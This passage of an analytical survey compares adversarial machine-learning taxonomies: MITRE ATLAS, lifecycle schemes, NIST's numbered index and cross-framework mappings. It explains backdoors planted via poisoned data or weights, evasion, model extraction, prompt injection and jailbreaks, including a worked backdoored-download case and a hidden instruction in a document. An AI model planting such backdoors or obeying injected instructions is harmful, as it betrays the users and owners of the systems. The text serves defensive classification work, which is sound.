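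The visitor may only have been testing for weaknesses. The outside address in the template uses a domain reserved for examples in documentation, so no attacker would have received any data there. The numbers in the model names appear to be times. If they are, the visitor created eight models in eight seconds, which suggests an automated script. Elzer and colleagues call the activity an exploitation campaign, and its classification in the matrix would be the same whether a criminal or a researcher was behind the script.

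Honeypots could still help to correct the maturity levels. MITRE rates queries designed to consume computing power as only "feasible", but Elzer and colleagues saw strangers find a honeypot on the internet and try such queries on it. The honeypots had no model behind them, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the attempts would have worked.

### Relations in the descriptions

The columns show which steps belong to one attack, but not why one step makes another possible. That information is in the descriptions, where MITRE links techniques to one another. In the entry for training a copy of a model through queries, MITRE explains that the attacker can use the copy to craft inputs that evade the original. In the entry for membership inference, which also covers learning general properties of the training data, it notes that some methods use such a copy. These links match the arrows from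 extraction to evasion and from extraction to distribution inference, two of the strongest in the graph of relations.

Other relations are missing from the entries where readers would expect them. The entry for training-data poisoning lists errors, bias, unsafe behaviour, poor performance and backdoors as effects, but not the leaks that Tramèr and colleagues found. Enabling relations are covered better here than amplifying ones, probably because someone who writes down an attacker's steps will notice that the attacker used a copied model, while an increase in leakage shows up only when someone measures it.

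The links are also easy to get wrong because they are written into ordinary text. In an entry that MITRE added in June 2026, a link labelled "Steal Web Session Cookie" has the ID number of Deploy AI Agent, an unrelated technique. A person would notice the mistake, but a program that built a graph from these links would add a false arrow.

Sorting attacks by purpose also makes some of them hard to classify. MITRE describes model extraction twice, in nearly the same words. The entry is Train Proxy via Replication if the attacker wants the copy to prepare another attack, and Extract AI Model if the attacker wants to avoid paying for the original. A company that sees thousands of suspicious queries to its malware detector can't tell which entry applies until the attacker uses the copy, because the queries look the same in both cases.

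MITRE can reasonably reply that analysts usually fill in a matrix after an incident, when the attack's purpose is clearer, and that an attack with several purposes should appear in several columns. ATLAS allows this overlap so that analysts can record the whole attack. This works well for investigators but less well for anyone who wants to count attacks, as the honeypot table shows.

ATLAS also covers more than some criticisms of it suggest. In December 2025, Cisco, the network equipment company, argued that ATLAS and other frameworks each covered only part of the field, in which it included harmful outputs and collusion between agents. The July 2026 ATLAS file includes jailbreaks, harm to users and society, and prompts that copy themselves between models. All of these require an attacker, so the criticism still holds for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice unprompted or for agents that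 start to cooperate on their own. ATLAS also covers the later stages of a network break-in, as MITRE added Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025.

Keeping ATLAS in line with ATT&CK takes continual work. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. The July ATLAS file still has the single tactic, so an analyst who uses both matrices has to decide which of the two new tactics an evasion belongs to. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) also adds AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, so some attacks may now have an entry in both matrices.

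MITRE has also turned ATLAS into a Knowledge Graph, which it plans to use as the source for an AI agent that works with the catalogue. A graph could record relations that columns cannot, if its links have labels such as "enables" or "amplifies". A link that means only that two techniques appeared in the same case study would add little to what the columns already record.

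## Taxonomies by stage of the model's lifecycle

A lifecycle taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen, such as data collection, training or use, whereas a threat matrix is organized by the attacker's steps. Barreno and colleagues' influence axis was a simple lifecycle taxonomy, because it separates attacks on training from attacks that do not interfere with it. Later surveys use more stages. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, Hu and colleagues placed attacks at stages that include data collection, preprocessing, training and inference (the stage at which a finished model answers queries). Chen and Babar also organized attacks by lifecycle stage and added advice on secure software development.

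### Three dates for one attack

The stage at which an attack "happens" can mean three different things:

- *Preparation*: when the attacker makes what the attack needs.
- *Entry*: when the attack first reaches the defender's system.
- *Effect*: when the attack does its harm.

A simple evasion attack enters the system and takes effect at the same time. An attacker may spend days altering a photograph, but the classifier mislabels it as soon as it is submitted.

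The three dates in the backdoored download fall in different stages of the model's lifecycle. The supplier plants the backdoor during training. The backdoor enters the company's system after training, when the company downloads the finished file. It takes effect at inference, months later, when the visitor wears the trigger. An analyst could therefore classify this attack under any of the three stages, depending on which date they use.

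Sometimes it is even unclear when an attack enters a model. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023 preprint) describes a model that is harmless at full size and gains a working backdoor only when somebody compresses it, for example to fit it on a phone. A company could test the full model, find no backdoor, and then complete the attack itself by compressing the model.

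The date of entry is usually the best one to file an attack by, because the defender can first act then. Preparation often takes place on computers that the defender never sees, and by the time the attack takes effect it may be too late. The record should also give the dates of preparation and effect, because the entry date alone doesn't show how long the backdoor was dormant.

### Five stages and three types of attack

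The most detailed lifecycle taxonomy is in two surveys by Baoyuan Wu and others, *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An earlier preprint by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) also covers defences. The table combines the two preprints, which use the same five stages and concentrate on image classification.

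| Stage | What the attacker does | What the defender controls | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Poisons data to plant a backdoor | The training data and the model's structure | Look for poisoned examples, or choose a more robust structure |
| Training | Plants a backdoor through the training process | The whole training process | Adversarial training, or training methods that resist poison |
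| Post-training | Edits the finished weights | The finished model, perhaps with a few clean examples | Test for a backdoor, work out its target label, or remove it |
| Deployment | Flips bits in the device's memory | The model on the device | Make the model tolerate faults, or check its fingerprint |
| Inference | Submits an adversarial example, or activates an earlier attack | The inputs | Detect or clean bad inputs, or add randomness to the answers |

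Of the three types of attack, backdoors can enter during pre-training or training, weight attacks during post-training or deployment, and adversarial examples only at inference. Backdoors and weight attacks both take effect at inference, so each appears in more than one stage. The project page for the surveys also distinguishes where a backdoor arises from where somebody activates it, but this distinction doesn't cover where the attacker prepares the attack.

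Weight attacks were the least practical of the three when the preprint appeared, because an attacker has to change specific bits in memory, which takes special equipment or detailed knowledge of the hardware. Wu and colleagues knew of no successful weight attack against a real system.

The stages are only the top level of the taxonomy. Within pre-training, for instance, Wu and colleagues sort backdoors by four choices that the attacker makes:

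x_ε = g₃(g₁(ε), g₂(D₀)) and y_ε = g₄(y₀).

Here g₁ makes the trigger, g₂ picks examples from the clean dataset D₀, g₃ merges the two and g₄ chooses the new label. An attacker might draw a pair of sunglasses, select a hundred photographs of strangers, paste the sunglasses onto them and relabel them all "employee". Each choice has its own classes, which the stage of an attack doesn't reveal. A trigger can be visible or hidden, and the same in every picture or different from one to the next. The attacker can also leave the labels alone and poison only pictures that already belong to the chosen class, which makes the poison harder for a person to spot.

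### One formula for all three types

Wu and colleagues also describe the three types with a single formula. Suppose x₀ is a photograph of a stranger at the company's door, with the correct label y₀, "stranger". The attacker wants an altered photograph x_ε to receive the label y_ε, "employee". The original model has weights w₀, and a tampered model has weights w_ε. The attacker chooses x_ε, w_ε or both to

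minimise S + C + I.

- S is *stealthiness*. It is small when the altered input or weights stay close to the originals.
- C is *benign consistency*. It is small when the model still labels ordinary inputs correctly.
- I is *adversarial inconsistency*. It is small when the model gives the altered input the label the attacker wants, which a person would not give it.

Each type of attack uses its own version of the three terms. In the table, f(x, w) is the answer that a model with weights w gives to input x, L measures how far an answer is from a label, and D measures the distance between two inputs or two sets of weights.

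| Attack | S | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | D(x₀, x_ε) | L(f(x₀, w_ε), y₀) | L(f(x_ε, w_ε), y_ε) |
| Weight attack | D(x₀, x_ε) + D(w₀, w_ε) | L(f(x₀, w₀), y₀) + L(f(x₀, w_ε), y₀) | L(f(x_ε, w_ε), y_ε) |
| Adversarial example | D(x₀, x_ε) | L(f(x₀, w₀), y₀) | L(f(x_ε, w₀), y_ε) |

In the last row, the weights stay at w₀ because the attacker changes only the input. C contains only the original photograph and the original model, so the attacker cannot affect it. C is a precondition that the model was right about the stranger before the attack. The rest of the row is the familiar problem of finding a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer.

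The first two rows have the same I and differ mainly in where the attacker starts. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training does not need an ordinary model to begin with, so w₀ is absent from the first row. An attacker who modifies the weights starts from a finished model and has to keep the modified model close to it.

### What the formula connects

The comparison helps explain why Li and colleagues cited Garg and colleagues' attack under two headings. In the formula, the attack is a weight attack because it starts from finished weights and stays close to them, and its result is a backdoor. Both headings are correct because they describe different parts of one problem.

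The formula also makes it easier to see that backdoors and adversarial examples both need an x_ε that looks like x₀, so a method of making one can help with the other. Wu and colleagues give two examples. Some attackers compute a single faint pattern that fools a model on many pictures, which is a form of evasion, and then use it as a backdoor's trigger. Others, who poison pictures without changing their labels, first use an adversarial change to erase the features that would normally identify each picture, so that a model trained on the pictures has to rely on the trigger.

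Enabling and amplifying relations are harder to find in the formula, because each row describes one attack. A researcher could replace w₀ with w_ε in the last row to ask precisely whether a backdoored model is easier to evade, but would need an experiment to answer the question. Wu and colleagues similarly leave open whether adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors or weight attacks.

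In the survey's preprint, Wu and colleagues thought the three types of attack were difficult to merge into one because they occur at different stages. In the abstract of the 2026 version, however, they warn that isolated defences are not enough against coordinated attacks over several stages. The later view is more convincing, because Tramèr and colleagues had already combined two stages by poisoning a model's training data so that the trained model would leak private data.

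Wu and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the study of predictions that disagree with human judgement. This definition excludes membership inference and model extraction, which don't change any predictions. They do discuss privacy among the beneficial uses of attacks. For example, people can alter their photographs to confuse face recognisers, or plant a backdoor in their own data to find out later whether somebody trained a model on it.

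Requiring benign consistency also excludes some other attacks. In a dictionary attack on a spam filter, the attacker wants the filter to fail on ordinary mail, so a small C is the opposite of the goal. The preprint places prompt injection outside the five stages, in a separate section on other kinds of model. A common formula can cover more attacks, since Wang and Luan's includes the extraction of both models and training data.

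### Where the defences sit

An attack and the best defence against it often belong to different stages. The defence preprint lists 15 kinds of defence:

| Attack | Kinds of defence | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | All except deployment |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | Pre-training, training and inference |
| Weight attacks | 2 | Deployment |

Adversarial examples appear only at inference, yet a developer can start to defend against them before training by choosing the model's structure. Defences against backdoors often start at a later stage than the attack. Wu and colleagues treat the download of an untrustworthy model as a training-stage attack, because the attacker made the backdoor during training. The customer had no part in that training, so the first defences available to them are post-training ones, such as searching the model for a trigger.

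The attack survey places the editing of finished weights in post-training, but Wu and colleagues list only defences against backdoors for that stage. Those defences may catch an edit that adds a trigger, but an attacker can also edit the weights so that the model gets one particular, unaltered photograph wrong, which leaves no trigger to find. The fingerprint checks at the deployment stage would not help either if the defender took the fingerprint after the edit.

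Defences can be as hard to assign to a stage as attacks. One method that Wu and colleagues list under pre-training looks for poisoned examples in a dataset by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It compresses the activations for all the examples in a class, divides them into two groups and measures how cleanly the groups separate. A clean split suggests that one group is poisoned. But the defender needs a model trained on the suspect data to get the activations, so the method can't be used until a round of training has taken place.

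### Four stages and two kinds of evasion

Tekeste and colleagues published another lifecycle taxonomy in May 2026. Its four stages are data collection and preparation, training, testing and evaluation, and deployment and monitoring. They started with 437 sources and ended with 253 references, which include some preprints and standards.

This taxonomy is much broader, covering language models, federated learning and attacks on privacy. In the training stage, for example, it includes the reconstruction of training data from shared gradients, although Tekeste and colleagues point out that such attacks often assume more knowledge of the model and its training than a real attacker would have. When a system retrains on data from its own use, the last stage also feeds back into the first.

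One lifecycle taxonomy is meant to sort attacks by injection point, a criterion close to point of entry, but it does not always follow that rule. Evasion and jailbreaks appear in both the third and fourth stages. In the third, testers attack the model under controlled conditions with full or partial knowledge of it. In the fourth, attackers exploit the deployed model with a limited number of queries and no view of its internals. Dashed arrows on the taxonomy's diagram connect the two.

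The arrows are useful because they show that a weakness found in testing may reappear after deployment, and few taxonomies record any relations between entries. But the testers are on the defender's side, so the entry in the third stage is a simulated attack, and only the one in the fourth is an attack in the usual sense. The division also conflates when an attack happens with what the attacker knows. If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can mount a white-box attack on the deployed model, and that attack fits neither description.

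Backdoors appear twice too, under data collection when the attacker poisons the data and under training when the attacker tampers with the model. The literature is hard to divide between these stages. Of the 13 works that Tekeste and colleagues cite for attacks on the training stage, ten are also cited for attacks on data collection. Some defences are equally hard to place. STRIP, for example, lays a suspect picture over several clean ones and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, a trigger may be forcing it. The check works only on a model that has already learned the backdoor, yet Tekeste and colleagues list it among the defences for data collection.

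Tekeste and colleagues admit that image and text research influenced their taxonomy. That influence may explain why testing is a separate stage, since image researchers have standard robustness tests, while teams building other kinds of system may have nothing comparable.

### Joining the lifecycle to ATLAS

Two studies from 2025 combine the lifecycle with ATLAS, MITRE's threat matrix for AI. *Towards Secure MLOps* assigns the tactics and techniques in ATLAS to the phases of MLOps, a set of practices for automating the work of building, releasing and monitoring models. It illustrates these tactics and techniques with real incidents or authorised tests. A second taxonomy matches defences to the attacks.

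A taxonomy based only on the model's lifecycle would have no place for some tactics, because they are steps in the attacker's own work. In reconnaissance, an attacker reads the victim's research papers, technical blogs and product pages. In resource development, the attacker rents computers or collects data similar to the victim's. *Towards Secure MLOps* treats both as preparatory phases that come before the attack on the pipeline.

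Publishing a poisoned model also counts as preparation in this scheme. Wu and colleagues put the same backdoor under training, and the company that downloads the model would say the attack began with the download. So two people could both classify attacks by lifecycle stage and still disagree about where this one belongs.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They used a group of programs built on a ChatGPT model to read more than 300 articles and extract the attackers' tactics and techniques, the weaknesses exploited and the lifecycle stages affected. They linked the results in a graph and added data from 854 software repositories to trace weaknesses in the tools for building models.

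Of the 93 threats, 55 came from papers, so a catalogue of incidents alone can leave out many. The conclusions about stages are less certain because the abstract and introduction differ. In the abstract, the main attack methods fall mostly on pre-training and inference. In the introduction, the stages that attackers target most are testing, inference, training and data collection. The two lists may count different things, but a company deciding which stage to protect first would reach a different answer from each. The introduction also gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional network, a design mostly used for images. Because the entries were extracted automatically, errors like this are a reason to check them by hand.

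Some of the threats that Foundjem and colleagues describe as missing from ATLAS resemble existing entries. They include the theft of commercial language models through queries and the leakage of memorised data. Earlier in 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues listed ATLAS techniques for extracting models and for data leakage from language models. The new material may therefore be particular methods or incidents rather than new kinds of attack.

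The backdoored download shows what the combination adds:

| Step | ATLAS tactic | Stage of the model's life | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier plants the backdoor | AI Attack Staging | Training | Preparation |
| The supplier publishes the model | Resource Development | Post-training | Preparation |
| The company downloads and loads it | Initial Access, then Execution | Post-training | Entry |
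| The visitor wears the trigger | AI Model Access | Inference | Effect |
| The door opens | Defense Evasion | Inference | Effect |

Only the stages show that the model passes from one organisation to another and that months go by before the last two steps, and only the tactics distinguish the supplier publishing the model from the company downloading it. Together, the two columns show that the company can't stop the attack in the first two rows but has two chances later. It can examine the model after the download, and it can watch the camera's pictures once the model is in use.

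Combining tactics with lifecycle stages works less well for ordinary break-ins. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes how one wrong setting at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, exposed passwords and gave access to its private code. An attacker with such passwords might change the data, the training program or the finished model, so the break-in doesn't belong to any single stage, even though its tactic is clear.

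### The three test cases by stage

| Test case | Preparation | Entry | Effect | Wu and colleagues | Tekeste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored download | Training, by the supplier | Post-training | Inference | Training, then inference | Training |
| Poisoned document | Outside the lifecycle | Inference | Inference | Outside the five stages | Deployment |
| Copied detector | Inference, by querying the original | Inference | Inference | Inference, for the evasion only | Deployment |

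The last column follows Tekeste and colleagues' rule of filing an attack where it enters.

The scheme suits the backdoored download best, because it records that the attack spans several stages, which the list of elements did not.

Classifying attacks by lifecycle stage adds little in the case of the poisoned document, where everything reaches the assistant at inference. Some assistants keep a memory between conversations, and a hidden instruction could stay there for weeks before it does any harm. Its entry and its effect would then be weeks apart but still belong to the same stage.

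This problem is worse for the copied detector. The attacker queries, copies and evades the original detector while it is in service, so a lifecycle taxonomy gives all three steps the same label and does not record their order. A model may spend a few days in training and several years in use, so a taxonomy with four stages before inference and one for everything afterwards has the least detail for the longest period. Wu and colleagues cover attacks prepared on a substitute model, but their definition does not include stealing a model.

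Of the four tests, a lifecycle taxonomy can do well on coverage if its author includes privacy attacks. It does badly on exclusivity unless everyone classifies attacks by the same date, and the choice of date also causes most of the disagreement about where attacks belong. It does only partly well on relations because it shows which attacks could come before others but seldom whether one helps another.

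### Whether the lifecycle scatters attacks

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize how lifecycle order works in practice, using the example of the AI Quality Management Guideline, a Japanese document whose fourth edition has a long section on security. They acknowledge its technical detail but find that its deeply nested sections spread the explanation of a single attack over several places, which may make the attack hard to understand as a whole.

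The surveys' treatment of backdoors supports this, since someone who wants to know how to deal with one has to read about eight kinds of defence in four stages. But the guideline's problem seems to come only partly from using the lifecycle. The places in it that Kiribuchi and colleagues mention are system impacts, attackers' goals and specific techniques, none of which is a stage. Dividing a text that way would scatter attacks even if it never mentioned the lifecycle. Kiribuchi and colleagues also recommend a simpler scheme of their own, sorted by technical method, so they have some stake in the comparison.

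An argument for sorting defences by stage is that defenders work by stage. Wu and colleagues argue that this sorting lines defences up with the attacks at each stage and lets readers compare defences that start from the same materials. A team that has only a finished model would find most of a chapter on all backdoor defences irrelevant, and would need only the few pages on post-training.

This reply is stronger for defences than for attacks. A defender's options change from one stage to the next, and checking a dataset has little in common with checking a camera's pictures, even if both checks look for the same trigger. But the attack is one plan by one attacker, and splitting its description across stages makes it harder to follow. A guide could describe each attack once, with its three dates, and list the defences by stage with a reference back to the attack. The company with the door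 camera would then read one account of the backdoor and two short lists of defences, for post-training and inference.

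## The NIST taxonomy and the mappings between frameworks

The taxonomy that NIST, the US standards institute, published in March 2025 classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues wanted it to unify earlier schemes under a standard terminology. Anyone who already uses another framework has to work out how its categories correspond to NIST's. Some organisations publish these correspondences as a mapping, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another.

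### Five axes and two kinds of AI

The five axes are:

- *System type*: predictive AI, such as a classifier, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.
- *Stage*: training or deployment.
- *Goal*: to damage availability, integrity or privacy, or, for generative AI only, to enable misuse.
- *Capabilities*: what the attacker can control or reach.
- *Knowledge*: white-box, gray-box or black-box. White-box here includes knowledge of the defences, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as a separate level.

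In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) counts four dimensions because he combines system type with stage. Yet system type shapes the taxonomy more than any other axis, since it divides the whole document into two halves, each with its own diagram and list of attacks.

Two differences support the split. One organisation often trains a large generative model that many others build applications on, so a weakness in the model can reach all of them. These applications also read documents and web pages while they run, which gives attackers a route that a simple classifier lacks. But the two types overlap because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The language model that Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned to classify short texts could fit either category.

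Misuse means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it, as when a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. The people this endangers may have nothing to do with the chatbot, so the attack fits poorly under the three traditional kinds of harm. Vassilev and colleagues don't divide misuse by the kind of harm, because the same techniques tend to work whatever the attacker wants from the model.

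The capabilities differ between the two halves:

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI | An attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Listed | Listed | Data poisoning |
| Model control | Listed | Listed | Model poisoning |
| Query access | Listed | Listed | Model extraction |
| Testing data control | Listed | Not listed | Evasion |
| Source code control | Listed | Not listed | A backdoor planted by a company hired to train the model |
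| Label limit | Listed | Not listed | Clean-label poisoning |
| Resource control | Not listed | Listed | Indirect prompt injection |

"Label limit" is really a restriction on the attacker, who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. For example, an attacker may submit a file to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious.

Each diagram connects attacks to the capabilities they require, so it shows shared requirements that a list of goals would hide. Black-box evasion, attacks that waste a model's time or energy, and most privacy attacks have three different goals, but all need query access. A team that caps queries to its malware detector can see from the diagram that the cap may hinder all three. The diagram doesn't show whether one of these attacks helps another.

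Vassilev and colleagues also use the same classes in their taxonomy for every domain they discuss: images, text, audio, video, network data and tables.

### The numbered index

The 2025 edition was the first to include an index that gives each attack a number. According to a NIST bulletin, the index should help people communicate efficiently and consistently. Vassilev also hopes companies will use it to build products that check compliance, which would need each number to have one clear meaning.

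A typical entry is NISTAML.018, prompt injection. The first two digits match a heading in the index: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply-chain attacks. The last digit identifies the attack. The fifth heading doesn't fit with the other four, because a supply chain is a route into a system and the others are goals.

The index has 36 entries, 16 for predictive AI and 20 for generative AI, but they use only 23 different numbers. The table shows some of the overlaps.

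| Attack | Number | Headings in the predictive half | Headings in the generative half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 018 | None | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | 015 | None | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Data poisoning | 013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | 023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Model poisoning | 011 | Availability | None |
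| Model poisoning | 026 | Integrity | None |
| Model poisoning | 051 | Supply chain | Supply chain |

Vassilev and colleagues keep the same number for prompt injection when it serves a second goal, but give model poisoning a new one. A search for 018 will therefore find every record of prompt injection, but a search for 011 will find only some records of model poisoning. A program that took the first two digits as the attacker's goal would also wrongly count every jailbreak as an availability attack, because jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection, whose number starts with 01.

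Some index entries don't match the rest of the document. The index lists evasion (022) and black-box evasion (025) side by side, but the text treats black-box evasion as a form of evasion. The index puts "Training Data Attacks" (037) under privacy, but in the text that number appears beside a paragraph on data and model poisoning. The generative half of the index omits model extraction and fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its safety restrictions, though both are in the diagram for generative AI.

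Since 3 June 2025, NIST's publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on page x, which contains all of the predictive index and the start of the generative one. The notice refers readers to a list of changes planned for a future revision, without describing the error itself. That list is worth checking before building software on the numbers. When NIST released the report, it planned yearly updates. The editions are dated 2023 and 2025, and no later one seems to have appeared by October 2026.

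### How the mitigations are attached

Vassilev and colleagues discuss defences directly after the attacks they are meant to stop, along with the limits of each. After evasion, for example, they recommend three: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing. Formal verification proves mathematically that no small change to an input will alter the answer, but it takes too much computation for large models. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise η to an input many times and uses the model's most frequent answer:

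g(x) = the class c that maximises Pr[f(x + η) = c].

An attacker's small change to x usually has little effect compared with the noise, and the defender can calculate a limit below which no change will alter the answer. The method gives this guarantee for only some inputs, and it lowers accuracy.

The best defence against poisoning depends partly on the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, which its owner will usually notice. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs and barely affects average accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that there are limits to any defence against poisoning aimed at a subgroup of the data.

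The NIST taxonomy covers defences against all privacy attacks on predictive AI in one section, which makes it easy to compare how a single defence affects each attack. Differential privacy limits membership inference and data reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Several studies also found that it failed to stop attackers from learning general properties of the training set.

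Relations between attacks also appear in the text. In the section on property inference, Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can learn more about a training set by poisoning it first, which is an amplifying relation. They also describe membership inference as a building block for extracting training data. The index links each number only to a passage, not to other numbers, so readers have to find these remarks themselves.

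### Eleven attack types sorted by method

Kiribuchi and colleagues published their guide three months after NIST's report and used the report as a major source, but they found its taxonomy too complex for practitioners. They object that it repeats descriptions and gives model poisoning three ID numbers. They also argue that indirect prompt injection (015) and "misaligned outputs" (027) are the same attack described in terms of two different objectives.

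Their own scheme sorts attacks by technical method and covers predictive and generative AI together. Its eleven types are model extraction, gathering information about training data, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency attacks, prompt stealing, prompt injection, code injection, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer.

Vassilev and colleagues explain the repetition by noting that attackers can use one technique for different goals. Someone assessing risk needs to know those goals. A hospital may worry most about leaked records and an online shop about downtime, and each can go straight to the heading that concerns it. The poisoning example shows that the goal can also affect the choice of defence.

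This is a good argument for recording the goal, but not for giving one attack three numbers, since prompt injection has only one. Kiribuchi and colleagues record impacts separately and link each type of attack to the ones it could have on a system. The hospital could start from "leaked training data" and follow the links back to the attacks that cause it. This keeps the information about harm while describing each attack only once.

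The eleven types still overlap because Kiribuchi and colleagues don't always sort by method. Energy-latency attacks are named for their effect, and the second type is named for what the attacker learns. Rowhammer is a method, but an attacker could use it to flip the 84 bits that gave Rakin and colleagues' image classifier a backdoor, and the result would also look like model poisoning.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) use a third solution in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They divide attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. They assign each technique to one objective but warn that a technique often supports several. The table compares how the three frameworks handle prompt injection.

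| Framework | Where prompt injection goes | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Under four goals, with one number | Adding up the entries counts it four times |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | In one entry, linked to six impacts | Readers need a second table to start from the harm |
| Cisco | Direct injection goes under "goal hijacking" | Someone worried about stolen data may not look there |

Cisco's framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, and it covers attacks on the connections between agents and their tools. Chang and colleagues rate it against other frameworks on seven points and give their own a "yes" on all seven. NIST gets one "yes", for covering the lifecycle, and six "partials". ATLAS gets a "no" for coverage of systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had begun adding techniques for attacking agents to it in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report.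 Cisco is not a neutral judge of rival frameworks, so the ratings are best read as showing what it wanted to include in its own.

### Following data poisoning through the mappings

Kiribuchi and colleagues published two mappings, one from their scheme to NIST's and one from their scheme to ATLAS. These rows show some of the matches, with ATLAS's names as they stood in 2025:

| Japanese institute | NIST | ATLAS |
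|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Clean-label poisoning, data poisoning, clean-label backdoor, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning | ML Supply Chain Compromise: Data; Poison ML Model; Poison Training Data; Erode ML Model Integrity; Erode Dataset Integrity |
| Evasion | Evasion, black-box evasion | Evade ML Model; Erode ML Model Integrity; Craft Adversarial Data |
| Energy-latency | Energy-latency | Cost Harvesting; Craft Adversarial Data |
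| Rowhammer | Model extraction | None |

Suppose an attacker poisons a malware detector so that it lets one particular file through. NIST classifies this as targeted poisoning, and the institute classifies it as data poisoning. A colleague who receives only the institute's category and looks up the NIST equivalent will find five in the table, including one attack that ruins the detector in general and two backdoors. The institute's category doesn't specify the attacker's goal, whether there is a trigger, or whether the attacker controlled the training labels, so the colleague has to go back to the original incident report to find out.

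The loss also occurs in the other direction. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction, while NIST puts all three under one number, 032. Neither framework is more detailed throughout, so an organisation can't avoid this loss by keeping all its records in one of them.

Chaining the two tables makes the problem worse. Five NIST entries and five ATLAS entries match data poisoning, so joining the tables through that row produces 25 pairs. Kiribuchi and colleagues claimed only that each entry is related to data poisoning, not that all 25 pairs correspond.

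A longer chain can even turn one attack into another:

1. NIST's evasion matches the institute's evasion.
2. The institute's evasion matches ATLAS's Erode ML Model Integrity.
3. Erode ML Model Integrity also matches the institute's data poisoning.
4. The institute's data poisoning matches NIST's targeted poisoning.

Every step is reasonable, since both attacks can make a model less reliable. But the chain starts with an altered input to a trained model and ends with tampered training data. "Matches" means something closer to "overlaps with" than "is identical to", which would make the first and last entries the same attack. Two entries that each overlap with a third may have nothing in common.

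The Rowhammer row has a different problem. Vassilev and colleagues mention Rowhammer as a way to extract a model, which explains the match. But an attacker who flips bits to make a photo-sorting service mislabel everything hasn't extracted the model. That attack seems closer to model poisoning (026), which Vassilev and colleagues describe in one place as directly modifying a trained model. Elsewhere, they say that poisoning happens during training, and under that definition flipping a bit in a running service has no obvious entry. Because the framework defines poisoning in two ways, a mapping to it can't settle where this attack belongs.

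Mappings also go out of date. MITRE has since replaced "ML" with "AI" in many ATLAS names and divided Cost Harvesting into three. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no ATLAS entry for property inference, but by July 2026 the entry for membership inference covered learning general properties of the training data.

The links between MITRE's own frameworks need the same care. The July 2026 ATLAS file still refers to ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE had already split in two. A program that follows the reference could treat all evasion as one of the two new tactics, or find no current tactic.

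### Graded links and missing categories

One way to make mappings safer is to record how good each match is. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, do this for 70 kinds of risk and 18 outside frameworks. Eticas is a company that audits AI systems. They show how the grades work for the leakage of personal data:

| Grade | Frameworks or clauses matched to leakage of personal data |
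|---|---|
| Exact | Four, including a category in the MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Close | Two, including the "data privacy" area in NIST's separate profile for generative AI |
| Narrow | One, the EU AI Act's clause on confidentiality attacks |

The last grade makes sense because data can leak without an attack, for example when a chatbot repeats one customer's details to another by accident. A reader of a plain table of matches could assume that the Act's clause covers such accidents too. Grades would also have helped with the chain from evasion to poisoning, since a program could be written not to follow two partial matches in a row.

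Galdon Clavell and colleagues also attach tests to their entries. For personal data, they use published results on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model never revealed email addresses from its context when asked for them without an example, but did so in 51% of trials when given one example of such a disclosure and in 84% when given three. They argue that, at the level of concepts, one mapped risk can supply evidence for all seven frameworks, in which case a team would need to run the test only once.

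This check used version 2.0.0 of the taxonomy. Version 3.0.0 broadened the category from personal data to sensitive information in general, and the old identifier now redirects to the new one. Old links therefore still work, but an exact match to the old category may no longer be exact, since company secrets are sensitive without being personal.

They also want gaps to be visible. Their entry for personal data lists leaks between customers of one service, although they have no test for these yet, so an auditor can see that a test is missing. This is better than leaving the subject out, but a taxonomy's map will show no gap for a kind of attack that everyone working on it has overlooked.

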